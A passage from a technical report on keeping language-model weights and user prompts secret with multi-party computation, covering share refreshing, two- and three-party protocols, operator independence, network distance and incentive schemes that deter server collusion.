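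Collusion also defeats the checks that are meant to guarantee correct answers. Servers 1 and 2 both hold the middle share of the weight, and server 3 does not. If both change it from 14 to 15, the weight becomes 6. Their copies still match, and server 3 has no copy to compare with them. Two colluding servers can reconstruct the number and choose its new value, while a single cheating server can only add an error to a number it cannot reconstruct.

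The simulation proof also fails. A simulator for servers 1 and 2 would have to produce three shares that add up to the weight without knowing the weight. Random shares would add up to the weight with probability 1/16 in the example and 1/2⁶⁴ in a 64-bit ring.

### Refreshing the shares

The servers can regularly replace their shares without changing the weights, which protects against a thief who breaks into one server after another. Ostrovsky and Yung, in *How to Withstand Mobile Virus Attacks* (1991), studied intruders that spread through a network like a virus. These intruders may infect every machine at some point, but only a limited number at once. Herzberg, Jarecki and colleagues, in *Proactive Secret Sharing* (1995), developed a practical way to protect long-lived secrets from them.

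Suppose a thief copies the 9 and 14 from server 1 and then loses access. The servers agree on three random numbers that add up to zero modulo 16, say 3, 6 and 7, and add them to the shares. The new shares are 12, 4 and 5, which still add up to 5 modulo 16. The thief now breaks into server 2 and copies the 4 and 5. By comparing the old 14 with the new 4, the thief can work out that the servers added 6 to that share, so the other two random numbers must add up to 10 modulo 16. They could be 3 and 7, 4 and 6, or any of 14 other combinations, each giving a different weight. Without the refresh, the thief would have had all three original shares.

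The random numbers have to be new. If the servers derived them from the long-lived keys they use to mask multiplications, a thief who had also copied server 1's keys could calculate the 3. The thief could then use the 3 and the 6 to work out the 7 and recover the weight. *Pivot*, a 2026 design for protecting a master key, has every server contribute its own randomness, so one honest contribution is enough. *Pivot* then requires the servers to erase the old shares and everything they used to make the change.

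Refreshing a language model's shares needs little network traffic, because each server can contribute a short random seed and all three can expand the combined seeds into the numbers they need. But each server has to rewrite all its shares, which take up 1.12 terabytes for a 70-billion-weight model. A thief inside a server during the refresh can see the seeds and convert old shares into new ones, so Herzberg and colleagues count that server as compromised both before and after the refresh.

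If a secret must last five years, refreshing the shares every week cuts the time thieves have to break into enough servers from five years to one week. Suppose each of three servers has an independent 1 per cent chance of a break-in every week, and its operator always removes the intruder before the next refresh. Over five years, thieves have a 98 per cent chance of breaking into at least two of the servers, but only about a 7 per cent chance of breaking into two in the same week.

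Refreshing the shares does not protect against someone who controls two servers at the same time. It also offers little protection against the operators themselves. Herzberg and colleagues assume that administrators can remove an intruder, for example by rebooting the server, but a dishonest operator is also the administrator and can't be relied on to do this. Two operators who each keep a copy of their shares from the same week can combine them years later, however often they have refreshed the shares since.

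### Who has to stay apart

The danger from collusion depends on who runs each server. In the table, "nobody" means no combination of the other participants can recover the secret by pooling shares. The last four arrangements use different protocols, which the following sections explain.

| Arrangement | Who must not collude to keep the weights secret | Who must not collude to keep prompts secret |
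|---|---|---|
| Three outside operators | Any two operators | Any two operators |
| Weight owner runs one server, outsiders run two | The two outsiders | Any two of the three, including the owner and one outsider |
| Owner, user and an outsider run one server each | The user and the outsider | The owner and the outsider |
| Owner runs two servers, an outsider runs one | Nobody | No protection from the owner |
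| One company rents three accounts and controls all the servers | No protection from that company | No protection from that company |
| Two-party computation between owner and user | Nobody | Nobody |
| Two-party computation between owner and an outside operator | Nobody | The owner and the operator |
| Owner and user, helped by a dealer | The user and the dealer | The owner and the dealer |
| Two outside servers, helped by a dealer | Any two of the three | Any two of the three |

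If the model's owner runs one of the three servers, only one pair instead of three could recover the weights: the two outsiders. If the owner became suspicious, it could stop the service by shutting its server down, but the outsiders would keep any weights they had already recovered.

If the model's owner runs two of the three servers, this protects the weights, because the outsider running the third server never has all three shares. But the owner can then read every prompt and must supply two-thirds of the computing. With that much hardware, it could serve the unprotected model itself much faster.

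A company can run the three servers on accounts with three different cloud providers. This gives some protection against a dishonest employee or a break-in at any one provider, but the servers are still a single trust domain because the company controls all three and can collect the shares. If it rents all three accounts from one provider, that provider can collect them too.

### Two-party computation

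In two-party computation, the owner can keep the complete weights on its own machines and work directly with the user. To multiply a weight of 5 by an input of 3, the user encrypts the 3 with homomorphic encryption and sends it to the owner. Without decrypting the input, the owner multiplies it by 5 and adds a random number, say 9. The user decrypts the result and gets 24, or 8 modulo 16. The owner keeps −9, or 7 modulo 16, as its share. The two shares add up to 15, and neither side has learned the other's number.

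Protecting the weights requires no non-collusion assumption here, because nobody else holds a share that the user could obtain. This kind of design is also more common. Das and colleagues classified 43 of the 62 systems they audited as two-party or client–server, six as using several servers, and six as using a helper.

The main drawback of using two parties instead of three is speed. With a model of about 7 billion weights, the two-party system BumbleBee takes about five times as long per token as PUMA, which uses three servers. For a 70-billion-weight model, Das and colleagues project 2.3 hours per token for BumbleBee and about 27 minutes for PUMA. The two systems ran under different conditions, so the ratio is approximate.

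Multiplication accounts for much of the difference. Rathee, Li and colleagues (2024), in *MPC-Minimized Secure LLM Inference*, report that multiplication takes up to 95 per cent of BumbleBee's running time. In three-party and dealer-assisted systems, operations such as comparisons and rounding take more than 88 per cent of the running time when the text is 2,048 tokens long. Three servers multiply quickly because each holds two shares of every number, which also lets any two of them reconstruct the weights.

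Two-party computation also prevents the model's owner from handing the work to someone else. *From Models to Services* points out that the owner has to run the protocol. Rathee and colleagues add that the user's side carries nearly the same load as the owner's, which rules out a phone or an ordinary laptop for a large model. An outside operator can take over the user's side if users send shares of their prompts to the operator and the owner. The operator still can't recover the weights, but it could read the prompts together with the owner.

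An owner who has adapted a public model can reduce the overhead by keeping only the adaptation secret. Rathee and colleagues restrict the private changes either to small additional matrices or to the final layers, so that the user's device can run the earlier, public layers normally. Together with a less demanding form of attention, these restrictions made inference 3.6 to 11.3 times as fast across several types of protocol, and the models typically kept more than 90 per cent of their performance. That speedup could offset the roughly fivefold overhead of doing without a third server, but the part that comes from public weights is unavailable when all the weights are secret.

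### Two servers and a dealer

Another way to speed up two-party computation is to add a dealer, which prepares random material before a request arrives and takes no part in answering it. *Sigma* (Gupta, Jawalkar and colleagues, 2024) uses this design for a model provider and a client. For every hidden number, the dealer chooses a random mask, and the two parties see only the masked number. If the input is 3 and the mask is 9, both parties see 12. The dealer also gives each party a key for every non-linear step. With these keys, the parties can compute shares of the correct result from 12 without learning that the input was 3.

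The dealer never sees the weights or the prompt, but it knows the masks. If it told the user that the mask was 9, the user could subtract 9 from 12 and recover the number. Similarly, a weight of 5 with a mask of 6 would appear to the user as 11, and the user could recover the weight if the dealer revealed the mask. SIGMA's security proof covers one corrupt computing party and assumes that the dealer is honest. The owner must therefore trust the dealer not to collude with any user or open a user account itself.

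SIGMA is much faster than PUMA once the dealer's keys are in place. With Llama2-13B, it took 38 seconds to answer and sent 19 gigabytes. However, the keys took up 419 gigabytes and took 41 seconds to generate and 357 seconds to transfer over a fast local network. The parties can use each set for only one request. For a 70-billion-weight model, Das and colleagues project 1.4 terabytes of keys and a 20-minute transfer, compared with less than two minutes for the calculation itself.

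This gets worse when the participants are far apart. Gupta and colleagues also tested a slower connection of 305 megabits a second with a delay of 60 milliseconds. Llama2-7B took 5.7 minutes to answer, not counting the keys. Sending its 255 gigabytes of keys at that speed would take nearly two hours. A dealer could deliver them in advance, but a busy service would keep running out of them.

Gupta and colleagues note that the two parties could generate the random material themselves with a two-party protocol. This would remove the need for a trusted dealer but bring back much of the overhead that the dealer avoids. *FuseFSS*, a faster successor, describes its dealer as conceptual and leaves open who would play that role. It also treats the model's weights as public unless stated otherwise, so its standard setting protects only the user's data.

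### More servers, or a higher threshold

An owner who fears that two operators will collude can use a larger group. With five servers and an honest majority, two colluding servers learn nothing, and three are needed to recover the weights. But with five servers, replicated sharing splits each weight into ten shares and gives six to every server, so storage for the 70-billion-weight model rises from 1.12 to 3.36 terabytes per server. Seven servers can withstand three colluders, but each would need 11.2 terabytes.

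Shamir's secret sharing (1979) avoids this growth because each server stores only one number per weight. The owner chooses a random curve that passes through the secret at position 0 and gives each server the height of the curve at a different position. Two points determine a straight line and three determine a parabola, so the type of curve sets the number of servers needed to recover the secret.

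The servers have to communicate more to calculate with these shares, but they can reduce traffic by placing several secrets on one curve, which is called packing. *Scalable Honest-majority MPC for Machine Learning from Mixed Secret Sharings* (Li, Hao and Chen, 2026) uses packing for non-linear steps and ordinary Shamir sharing for matrix products. Compared with the best earlier system, this cut traffic by a factor of 3.6 to 6.1 and made inference over long-distance connections 1.5 to 4.3 times as fast. However, for a given number of servers, the more secrets each curve holds, the fewer colluders it takes to break the scheme.

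Dishonest-majority protocols protect the secret even if only one server stays honest. In the simplest version, each server holds only one share. Two servers that pool their shares, 9 and 14, learn nothing about the weight, because the missing share could be any number from 0 to 15. But the servers need encryption or specially prepared random material for every multiplication.

To compare these options, suppose each operator has an independent 5 per cent chance of leaking its shares while the model is valuable:

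| Group | Servers needed to recover the weights | Chance that the weights leak |
|---|---|---|
| Three servers, honest majority | 2 | 0.7 per cent |
| Five servers, honest majority | 3 | 0.1 per cent |
| Three servers, dishonest majority | 3 | 0.01 per cent |

Moving three operators to a dishonest-majority protocol therefore reduces the risk more than adding two operators to an honest-majority one, but it is also likely to be much slower. *Federated Inference* (2026) timed a small neural network in CrypTen, a software library for calculating on shares. Inference took 0.47 seconds with two parties and 1.81 seconds with four, before any network delay. The SMASH system by Lv and colleagues is better suited to operators in different cities, because the number of communication rounds after a request arrives stays the same however complex the calculation is.

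A dealer can also speed up these protocols. *One Proof to Rule Them All* (Brüggemann, Nof and Schneider, 2026) combines a dealer with compact proofs that the servers have followed the protocol. *Efficient and High-Accuracy Private CNN Inference with Helper-Assisted Malicious Security* (2025) describes a similar arrangement, in which all but one of the computing parties may be malicious as long as none of them colludes with the helper. With five computing parties, any four could pool their shares and learn nothing, but the guarantee would fail if even one of them colluded with the helper.

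All the percentages in the table depend on the operators being independent. If there were also a 1 per cent chance of a single event exposing every server, such as the theft of a password that works on all of them, the total risk would stay above 1 per cent no matter how many servers the owner added.

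## How independent are the operators who could run the servers?

To judge whether the operators would fail separately, a weight owner needs to know who would run the servers, what each operator could gain from the weights, and what the operators have in common.

### Why operators might keep their shares apart

The usual justification for assuming non-collusion dates from *Outsourcing Multi-Party Computation* (Kamara, Mohassel and Raykova, 2011), which studied how weak devices such as phones could hand most of a joint computation to a cloud server. They obtained much more efficient protocols by assuming that certain participants do not collude. They argued that collusion is often unlikely because it is infeasible or too expensive, because physical barriers or the law prevent it, or because the parties' interests conflict. They also pointed out that if ordinary malware infects one machine and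 a dedicated attacker breaks into another, nobody has the data from both.

Designers still rely on this list. *P2RAG* (Ming, Wang and colleagues, 2026), which describes a system that searches private documents using two servers, repeats the list and adds two commercial examples. The messaging service Signal spreads key backups over protected hardware from different manufacturers, and the cryptocurrency company Coinbase splits a signing key between its own server and the customer's device. Confidential serving would need two unrelated companies to agree to act as operators, but neither example depends on such an agreement.

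A later argument relies on competition. Deng, Zhao and colleagues (2024), in *MORSE*, imagine two rival cloud companies with one share each. If one reveals its share, the other has evidence of a data leak, which it can use to get its rival punished under privacy law and take its customers. Both companies therefore keep their shares to themselves. Liu, Ostrovsky and colleagues (2025), in *Fast Networks for High-Performance Distributed Trust*, argue similarly that any evidence of misbehaviour would damage a large provider's reputation, which would probably cost it more than the stolen data was worth.

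The competition argument is strongest when one company makes an offer that the other would rather report than accept. It is weaker once two companies have exchanged shares, because neither can expose the other without admitting its own part. A company that receives a share it never asked for can report its rival, but it can also say nothing and keep whatever it learns by combining that share with its own.

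### How these reasons apply to weights

Liu and colleagues mainly have banks and hospitals in mind, and they give no figures for the value of the data or the reputational damage. Model weights may be more tempting to steal than patient records. A cloud company would struggle to profit from a hospital's files without attracting attention. But it could study a stolen model in private or train its own model on the stolen model's answers, and customers would see only the improved product.

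Amazon, Google and Microsoft have large cloud businesses to lose, so the reputation argument applies most strongly to them. The rivalry between their own AI models also makes a formal agreement to collude less attractive, since two companies that both obtained the weights would catch up with the owner but gain no advantage over each other. This rivalry does less to deter an employee who wants to help a colleague at the other company, or a team that finds a rival's share on a misconfigured disk.

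A university or a small hosting company may have no competing model, but it has less revenue at stake and usually fewer security staff. A larger company could also buy the hosting company.

Hardware requirements further narrow the choice of operators. A machine with eight Nvidia H100 chips has 640 gigabytes of fast memory. One server's shares of a 70-billion-weight model take up 1.12 terabytes, so each operator needs two such machines to hold them. For a model with a trillion weights, each operator needs 25 machines, or 200 chips, before reserving any memory for the calculation. A busy service would run many copies of the model, and each copy would need this much hardware. Plenty of organisations could host a small model, but the owner of a popular frontier model has to find three operators among the far fewer that could host it.

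Payment can also connect the operators. If the weight owner hires all three, it has a strong reason to keep the shares of its weights apart, but it could press two of the operators for users' prompts. If an inference company hires all three, it becomes an important customer of every operator, even though it is not supposed to be able to read the weights. It might ask two operators for remote access to fix a fault, and they might agree without intending to steal a model. The owner can reduce this risk by signing its own contract with each operator that forbids such access.

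The legal argument also needs adjusting, because privacy law protects personal data, not model weights. An owner of weights would mostly rely on contracts and trade-secret law, which may deter companies with assets and a reputation in the owner's country but do little to deter a foreign intelligence service.

An intruder looking for weights is also unlikely to stop at one server, because the shares on it are useless alone. A competent attacker would plan from the start to break into two. Kamara and colleagues' example, in which unconnected intruders compromise different machines, fits accidental infections better than targeted theft.

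### Causes that reach two servers at once

Two operators can be honest and have no contact with each other, and still lose their shares to the same cause.

| Shared cause | How it could expose two servers |
|---|---|
| Software | Both operators install the same faulty or sabotaged update |
| Chip vendor | One flaw lets an attacker read memory on every server with that vendor's chips |
| Administrator | One contractor, or one stolen password, has access to both sites |
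| Parent company | One operator buys the other, or the same group owns both |
| State | One court or agency can give orders to both operators |
| Intruder | One group deliberately breaks into both |

A worked example shows how much this matters. Suppose each server has a 1 per cent chance of compromise in a year, and the three are independent. Thieves can get the weights if exactly two servers fall, which can happen in three ways, or if all three do:

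3 × 0.01² × 0.99 + 0.01³ ≈ 0.0003, or 0.03 per cent.

That is about a thirtieth of the risk with a single server. Now suppose half of each server's risk comes from a cause common to all three, such as a bad update. There is a 0.5 per cent chance that everything falls together, and each server has a further 0.5 per cent chance of falling by itself:

0.005 + 0.995 × (3 × 0.005² × 0.995 + 0.005³) ≈ 0.0051, or 0.51 per cent.

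The weights are now 17 times as likely to leak, even though each server is individually as safe as before, so three servers offer only about twice the protection of one.

The percentages are illustrative, but they show that an owner should spend money on reducing the risks the operators share. If every operator halves the risk specific to its own server, the total risk falls only from 0.51 to 0.50 per cent. Halving the common risk lowers it to 0.26 per cent. Causes that affect only two servers also matter. If each pair of operators has its own 0.1 per cent risk of being compromised together, the three pairs add about 0.3 percentage points, ten times the total risk for independent servers.

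Software is hard to diversify because the servers have to follow the same protocol exactly. Three teams could write compatible programs separately, but they would need a detailed common standard, and Savage and Thomson's draft specification for three-party multiplication has expired. It is simpler for all three operators to install the same program, but then a single bug or backdoor could compromise all three servers. Using chips from different vendors can reduce the risk of a shared hardware flaw.

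Corporate ties are easy to overlook. *A New Paradigm for Server-Aided MPC* (Scafuro and Verber, 2025) illustrates its method with a client who picks servers from Google, IBM and Red Hat. IBM has owned Red Hat since 2019, so it would control two of the three servers. In a system that any two servers can break, IBM could recover everything.

State orders to operators matter most when the state could not get the secret from its owner instead. An American developer gains little protection from the American government by choosing foreign operators, because the government could order the developer to hand over the weights. It gains more protection from other governments if no foreign state has authority over two of its operators. A European user of the same service might instead want at most one operator under American authority, to protect prompts.

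### The difficulty of finding a second and third party

No organisation can create an independent operator by itself, because it still controls anything it sets up. Dauterman, Fang and colleagues (2022) observe in *Reflections on trusting distributed trust* that many academic papers simply assume non-colluding servers exist. A developer who hands control to other organisations has to persuade them to take part and then coordinate every test, repair and update with them.

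Dauterman and colleagues surveyed real systems and found that developers had either separated control properly at great effort or made compromises. Meta built a system for measuring advertising jointly with its advertisers, and connecting each new advertiser took months at first. Several companies that look after cryptocurrency split each signing key among tamper-resistant devices, but a single company installs and maintains all the devices. Customers have to trust that the company installed them honestly. If the company locks itself out afterwards for safety, it can no longer fix bugs.

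According to *Flock* (Kaviani, Tan and colleagues, 2024), a suitable third party must be willing to run someone else's program while keeping everyone out, including the customer who asked for it. It must also be secure, stay online, keep logs, recover quickly from faults and have a reputation that users trust. Signal had trouble finding organisations that met such conditions, and for the same reason many cryptocurrency wallets split keys only between the company and the customer.

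*Flock* removes the need to search for other parties by letting each user set them up. Software on the user's device opens accounts with several cloud companies and installs the programs there, so the application's developer never controls them. In tests on Amazon, Microsoft and Google clouds, this added about 5 per cent to the delay on average, and the cloud bill was between 0.68 and 2.27 times that of a conventional arrangement.

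However, *Flock* works only when all the secret inputs to a computation belong to one user. Confidential serving combines the owner's weights with the user's prompt, so whichever of them controlled all the accounts could read the other's secret. Public weights would remove this problem, but *Flock* runs programs in short bursts, which suit signing a payment better than running a language model.

Dauterman and colleagues propose that users check the servers instead of choosing them. Attestation, together with a permanent public log of every update, exposes an operator who secretly installs different software. These measures do not protect against a bug in the published program or an unnoticed backdoor that the developer has hidden there.

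An owner worried only about cloud companies can administer all three servers itself, at three different clouds, because it already knows the weights. This arrangement does not protect users from the owner.

If users want protection as well, they and the owner have to agree on the operators. Scafuro and Verber point out that people who share a system may trust different companies or already have contracts with them. In an ordinary system, they also all lose privacy once too many servers are corrupt. Scafuro and Verber's alternative lets each participant choose its own servers and decide how many corrupt ones to tolerate. An owner could then split its weights among three companies, and a hospital could split its prompts between two others.

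This flexibility makes the computation much less efficient. Each participant must allow for the possibility that everyone else chose only corrupt servers, so the computation has to stay secure even if just one server is honest. That requirement rules out the fast multiplication that makes three-party secret sharing attractive. Scafuro and Verber describe both of their protocols as inefficient and present them as proof that the idea is possible, not as systems ready for use.

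### Systems that already have separate operators

Exposure Notifications Private Analytics, a project that began in 2020, measured how well phone alerts about COVID-19 contacts were working. Each phone split its measurements into two shares and sent them to two servers, which calculated totals without seeing any one phone's data. According to Dauterman and colleagues, the Internet Security Research Group (ISRG) ran one server and the US National Institutes of Health ran the other. ISRG is the non-profit behind Let's Encrypt, which issues free security certificates for websites.

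*Exposure Notifications Private Analytics* (Geoghegan, 2022) describes a project that put its two servers on Amazon's and Google's clouds so that neither company held both shares. This caused practical problems. A program on Amazon's cloud had to exchange credentials four times before it could read a file on Google's. Each account and permission involved added a chance of a mistake that would undermine the cryptography. A full test needed two phones and three servers from at least three organisations, which had no common release process or calendar. Debugging was also harder because correct and corrupted intermediate values both look random.

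Phones also relied on a certificate authority controlled by Apple to certify which encryption keys belonged to the two servers. Anyone who took over that authority might have been able to get phones to accept false keys for both servers. Three operators of a language model would face the same problem when a user's device looks up where to send its shares.

ISRG later turned this work into a permanent service called Divvi Up, in which ISRG runs one server and the customer runs the other. Mozilla uses it to collect statistics from its Firefox browser. Jones and Geoghegan (2026), who work on the service, report in *Production Multi-Party Computation Is Here* that it has processed more than 4.5 billion reports in over three years, with peaks above 450 million a week. They write that finding an independent party willing to run the second server was a harder barrier than any technical one, and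 that most would-be users of the method had failed to find one.

Divvi Up shows that one trusted non-profit can fill that role for many customers, but its work is very different from serving a language model. It calculates only simple statistics, such as sums, counts and histograms, on ordinary rented machines. Anyone who combined the two shares of a report would learn one measurement from one browser rather than a whole model.

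World's iris-matching system is a closer comparison because it runs a heavy three-party computation on a permanent database. World is a digital identity project that scans people's eyes to check that nobody has registered twice. The system's first version used two servers. According to Least Authority's *World* (2024), a summary of a security audit, the second version used three and split the data differently.

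Biometric Update's *World, Trust Stamp each unveil biometric MPC partnerships* names four organisations that operate World's system: the blockchain company Nethermind, the University of Erlangen-Nuremberg, the Korea Advanced Institute of Science and Technology, and a research centre at the University of California, Berkeley. The World Foundation and Tools for Humanity, the two organisations behind the project, run none of the servers. The latest version of the system hides values the servers could previously read, including the similarity scores between iris codes, according to Crowdfund Insider's *World ID Privacy and Performance Now Enhanced with AMPC* (2025).

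This is good evidence that outside organisations will run demanding machines to keep someone else's secret. The universities are attractive operators because they have reputations to protect and little commercial use for iris codes. A frontier language model would be much more useful to them, at least as a research tool. Serving one would also take more bandwidth. *Large-Scale MPC* estimates that a full-scale version of the iris system would need a total of 130 gigabytes a second. The earlier projection for a 70-billion-weight model with 1,000 users was 23 terabytes a second, nearly 180 times as much.

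Storage needs the same separation as computation. Biometric Update describes Nethermind both as an operator and as the company that stores the database of anonymised iris data. If one company stored every operator's shares, it could read the data on its own. A backup company used by two operators of a language model could do the same.

The pool of willing operators also seems small. TACEO, an Austrian company that helped build World's system, has since launched its own network for computing on hidden data. Its operators include the Czech Technical University in Prague and, again, Nethermind, according to The Next Web's *Austrian startup TACEO launches a network that runs sensitive computation*. If the same few companies run servers for many customers, break-ins at two of them could expose many customers' secrets.

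*Large-Scale MPC* suggests that the Red Cross could easily find three non-colluding operators for a similar system that stops people from claiming aid twice. That is plausible because the Red Cross can look for organisations with no use for the data. But a frontier developer needs operators with very large numbers of AI chips, and many companies that own that many chips are developing competing models.

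### The cost of distance

Independence is easier when the servers are far apart, in different companies' buildings and under different governments. But the servers need to be close together to be fast, because each round of communication takes at least as long as a message takes to travel between two of them.

Suppose, for illustration, that a model has 80 layers and needs 50 rounds for each, or 4,000 rounds per token. A system without better methods than PUMA's would need more, because PUMA took about 200 rounds for GELU alone. Light takes about one microsecond to travel 200 metres through optical fibre, and about one millisecond to travel 200 kilometres.

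| Approximate distance | Time per round | Waiting time per token |
|---|---|---|
| 6,000 kilometres | 30 milliseconds | 120 seconds |
| 200 kilometres | 1 millisecond | 4 seconds |
| 20 kilometres | 0.1 milliseconds | 0.4 seconds |
| Directly connected machines | 1 microsecond | 4 milliseconds |

These times cover only the waiting between rounds, not the calculation itself. To keep the wait below one second per token, the servers would have to be within about 50 kilometres of each other, even with perfectly straight cables and no delay in the equipment. Different operators could run servers that close together in one city, but the servers could be in different countries only near a border. Around Basel, for example, there could be one each in Switzerland, France and Germany.

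Distance matters less for jobs that can wait, because the servers can process other requests in the meantime.

Distant operators would still pay for the traffic, because cloud companies charge for data that leaves their networks. At an illustrative 5 cents per gigabyte, the 2.3 gigabytes that a 70-billion-weight model might send per token would cost about 12 cents, and a 300-token answer would cost about $35 in network charges alone.

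Researchers usually avoid both problems in their tests by putting the servers close together. PUMA's timings came from three machines in Alibaba's cloud, and *Large-Scale MPC* expects real servers for iris matching to have fast links within the same data centre. If one company owns that data centre, it can physically reach every share, even if other organisations administer the servers.

Liu and colleagues argue that a system does not have distributed trust if one administrator controls all the servers or one cloud company hosts them. A malicious employee of that company could read the memory of every server. They add that customers who are willing to trust a single cloud company might as well let it do the whole computation on ordinary data, which would be much simpler and faster.

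### What faster local networks could gain

Liu and colleagues also tested how much speed a good local network could add. They connected two servers directly by cable, first with ordinary 10-gigabit network cards and then with 200-gigabit cards. The ordinary cards had a round-trip time of about 800 microseconds, while the faster ones could deliver a message in about one microsecond. One server held a 1,024-by-1,024 matrix, the other held a vector of 1,024 numbers, and together they multiplied the two. The test assumed that both servers were semi-honest.

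The team tested two kinds of protocol. One was garbled circuits, in which one party encrypts an entire calculation step by step and the other works through it. This requires a lot of data but few rounds of communication. The faster network cards alone made little difference because the processors were the bottleneck. The team then used remote direct memory access (RDMA), which lets network cards move data without involving the operating system, and streamlined the program and its encryption. Together, these changes made the calculation run about 4.5 times as fast. Removing the network entirely gave no further gain.

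The other protocol was based on secret sharing and needed many rounds of communication. Its first RDMA version was slower than the original because it collected data into large batches, when the servers needed small messages quickly. The team changed it to send each message immediately and to stop switching between parallel tasks, since switching now took longer than sending a message. The final version was about 10 times as fast as the original and 40 times as fast as the first RDMA version.

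These gains are relative to an ordinary local network, not a connection between distant cities. They may not carry over fully to three-party secret sharing, because three servers with replicated shares can do this multiplication in a single round. With three servers, the benefit would come mainly in comparisons, softmax and other steps that need many rounds.

Liu and colleagues estimate that moving from distant servers to a well-designed local system could eventually make such computations 1,000 times as fast, though they call this optimistic. The estimate multiplies a gain of up to 10 times that others measured when moving from a long-distance to a local network, their own gain of up to 10 times, and another 10 times that they expect from more processor cores and network cards. In their tests, each server used a single core and at most about 30 of the 200 gigabits per second available.

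### Separate operators in neighbouring buildings

Liu and colleagues propose three ways to get this speed without giving up independence, all of which keep the operators separate but physically close.

The most direct way to get independent operators is for large companies to build small data centres next to each other, for example on the same city block. Each company would own its building and employ its own staff and guards. The links would be cheap, since a 150-metre cable that carries 200 gigabits a second costs about 500 dollars. The companies would still depend on the same chip vendors and would normally be under the same government. If a shared government is a concern, Liu and colleagues suggest building on both sides of a national border. Neighbouring buildings might also share a power supply, which threatens the availability of the service more than the secrecy of the weights.

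Few organisations can build data centres, so the second proposal is for the large companies to rent out this arrangement as a service. A customer would split its data and send one share to each company. Only the data would travel over a long-distance connection, while the much heavier traffic between the servers would stay on the short cables. This fits confidential serving well, because the owner sends the weights once and users send only short prompts. Liu and colleagues knew of no such service when they wrote in 2025. It would also depend on the reputation argument, and cloud companies that have their own models would most likely hold the shares.

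The third proposal uses colocation centres, which provide space, power and network connections for customers' own servers. Three operators could put their machines in the same building and pay for direct cables between them. They would not need a cloud company, and each would control its own software. Smaller operators with no competing models could take part if they had the money for enough chips.

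If all three operators keep their servers in the same building, the building's owner has physical access to all of them. A dishonest owner could attach a device to a server's memory connections and copy the shares as they pass. A search warrant for the building might cover all three operators' equipment, and a burglar would need to get past only one set of guards.

Liu and colleagues suggest enclosing each server in a tamper-proof cage with sensors that erase the memory, cut the power or destroy the machine if someone opens the cage. They leave the design of such cages to future research. A false alarm would stop the service until the operator had reloaded the model's shares, which take up more than a terabyte for each running copy of a 70-billion-weight model. Operators could instead, with no further research, post their own employees beside the machines or hire guards. But each operator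 would need people there day and night, and two operators that hired the same security company would again have a common weakness.

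## Can collusion be detected or made unprofitable?

Collusion leaves no trace in the protocol. Dziembowski, Faust and colleagues (2024) point out in *Secret Sharing with Snitching* that the owner of a shared secret cannot tell that the servers have pooled their shares, let alone prove it to a judge, unless the owner can listen in on an unprotected channel between them. Designers often don't try to solve this problem. In *Silent Guardians*, for example, Li and Zhang (2026) propose using two independent clouds, such as Amazon's and Microsoft's, consider collusion between them unlikely in practice, and leave stronger protection to future work.

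An owner who wants more than that can look for traces of collusion or try to make it a bad bargain for the operators.

### What contracts, audits and logs can show

A contract can forbid operators from disclosing shares, give the owner a right to inspect their servers, and set the damages in advance. To collect the damages, the owner still has to show that a particular operator broke the contract.

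An owner who finds a copy of the model for sale can recognise its own weights, but cannot tell from them who leaked the model. Any pair of operators would have recovered exactly the same numbers, and a thief could also have taken them from the owner's laboratory. An owner with several groups of three servers could give each group a slightly different version of the model. The owner could then trace a stolen copy to one group, unless the thief had altered the weights enough to hide the difference, but could not tell which two operators were responsible. If a company only studies the stolen model in private, the owner may never find a copy.

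Access logs record which accounts read the files containing the shares, when backups ran and who connected from outside. They can expose an employee who copies a terabyte at night. They are much weaker evidence about the operator, which runs the logging software and can read a disk or memory chip without going through that software. If the servers send each entry to an outside auditor as it is written, the operator cannot rewrite the log later, but it can still leave entries out. A log of network traffic also would not reveal a short key that someone had copied onto paper.

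Auditors can check conditions that make collusion harder, such as whether the operators have different administrators, owners and backup companies. They cannot rule out a second copy of the shares somewhere else, so a clean audit is poor evidence that the operators have not colluded, even though it is good evidence that they are separate.

### Paying the first colluder to confess

Colluders know what they have done, so the owner can try to give each one a reason to report the others. Competition authorities do this with price-fixing cartels by sparing the first member that confesses. *More is Merrier* (Gong, Henry and colleagues, 2022, revised 2025) proposes a similar scheme for private information retrieval, in which a user fetches an entry from a database held by several servers without revealing which entry. Much of the reasoning applies to other shared secrets. The scheme relies on most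 servers being rational, meaning that each does whatever pays it best, but not on any server being honest.

A game illustrates the idea. A host picks a secret bit, 0 or 1, at random and splits it among k players, who can recover it only if all of them combine their shares. Anyone may guess the bit in public. The first correct guesser wins $2, and every other player loses $4. A wrong guess costs the guesser $4.

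A player who guesses blindly is right half the time, and expects to lose a dollar:

½ × 2 − ½ × 4 = −1.

Suppose two players pool their shares. Each can win $2 by announcing the bit first but will lose $4 if the other is faster, so both rush to announce it. If they are equally fast, each again expects to lose $1. With three equally fast players, each expects to lose $2, because each has only a one in three chance of being first. Players who foresee this do not pool their shares.

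In the full scheme, each server leaves a deposit with a payment program that everyone can inspect. A server that has colluded can report it by sending the program something it could have computed only with the other servers' data. The first to report keeps its deposit, while the others lose a penalty and their fee. False reports lead to a fine. For a single secret, collusion does not pay if

fee + (k − 1)/k × penalty > value of the secret to each colluder.

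The left side is the expected cost of colluding. In this calculation, a colluder gives up its fee and also pays the penalty unless it reports first. With k equally fast colluders, each has a (k − 1)/k probability of not reporting first. Avoiding the penalty is enough incentive to report, so the scheme needs no further reward.

Any two of the three servers can recover a model's weights, so k is 2. If the weights are worth $1 billion to each colluder and the fee is $10 million, the penalty must exceed $1.98 billion. As the fee shrinks, the required penalty approaches $2 billion.

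Each of the three operators would have to deposit that much, because a penalty would not deter an operator that could not pay it. If the money could otherwise earn 5 per cent a year, each operator would forgo about $100 million annually and would expect the owner to cover the loss. Large cloud companies could afford the deposit, but most universities and small hosting companies, which have less use for the weights, could not.

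The penalty also makes exchanging shares dangerous for colluders. Suppose server 1 sends server 2 a false share and receives a true one. Server 1 can then recover the weights alone and report its partner without risk. Gong and colleagues show that when the condition holds, a rational server either refuses to collude or sends false data.

This mistrust disappears if two operators trust each other completely, for instance because one group owns both. They never report each other, so they never pay a penalty, and one such pair is enough to expose the weights.

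A server could also collude just before it leaves the service, or sell its data afterwards. Gong and colleagues suggest holding its deposit until a protection period ends, or requiring proof that it has erased its memory. To protect model weights, the period would have to last as long as the model is worth stealing. Proof of erasure would not rule out a copy on another machine.

### The same partners every day

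Prompts are harder to protect this way than weights, because every request gives the operators a new secret to steal. A server that reports its partner today loses the profits of future collusion. Gong and colleagues therefore add a reward for reporting and use a large pool of interchangeable servers, from which each user picks a few at random. A server then rarely meets the same partner twice and has little to lose by reporting. If users pick two servers from a pool of N, the reward must exceed

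δ/(1 − δ) × 1/(N − 1) × value of the secret,

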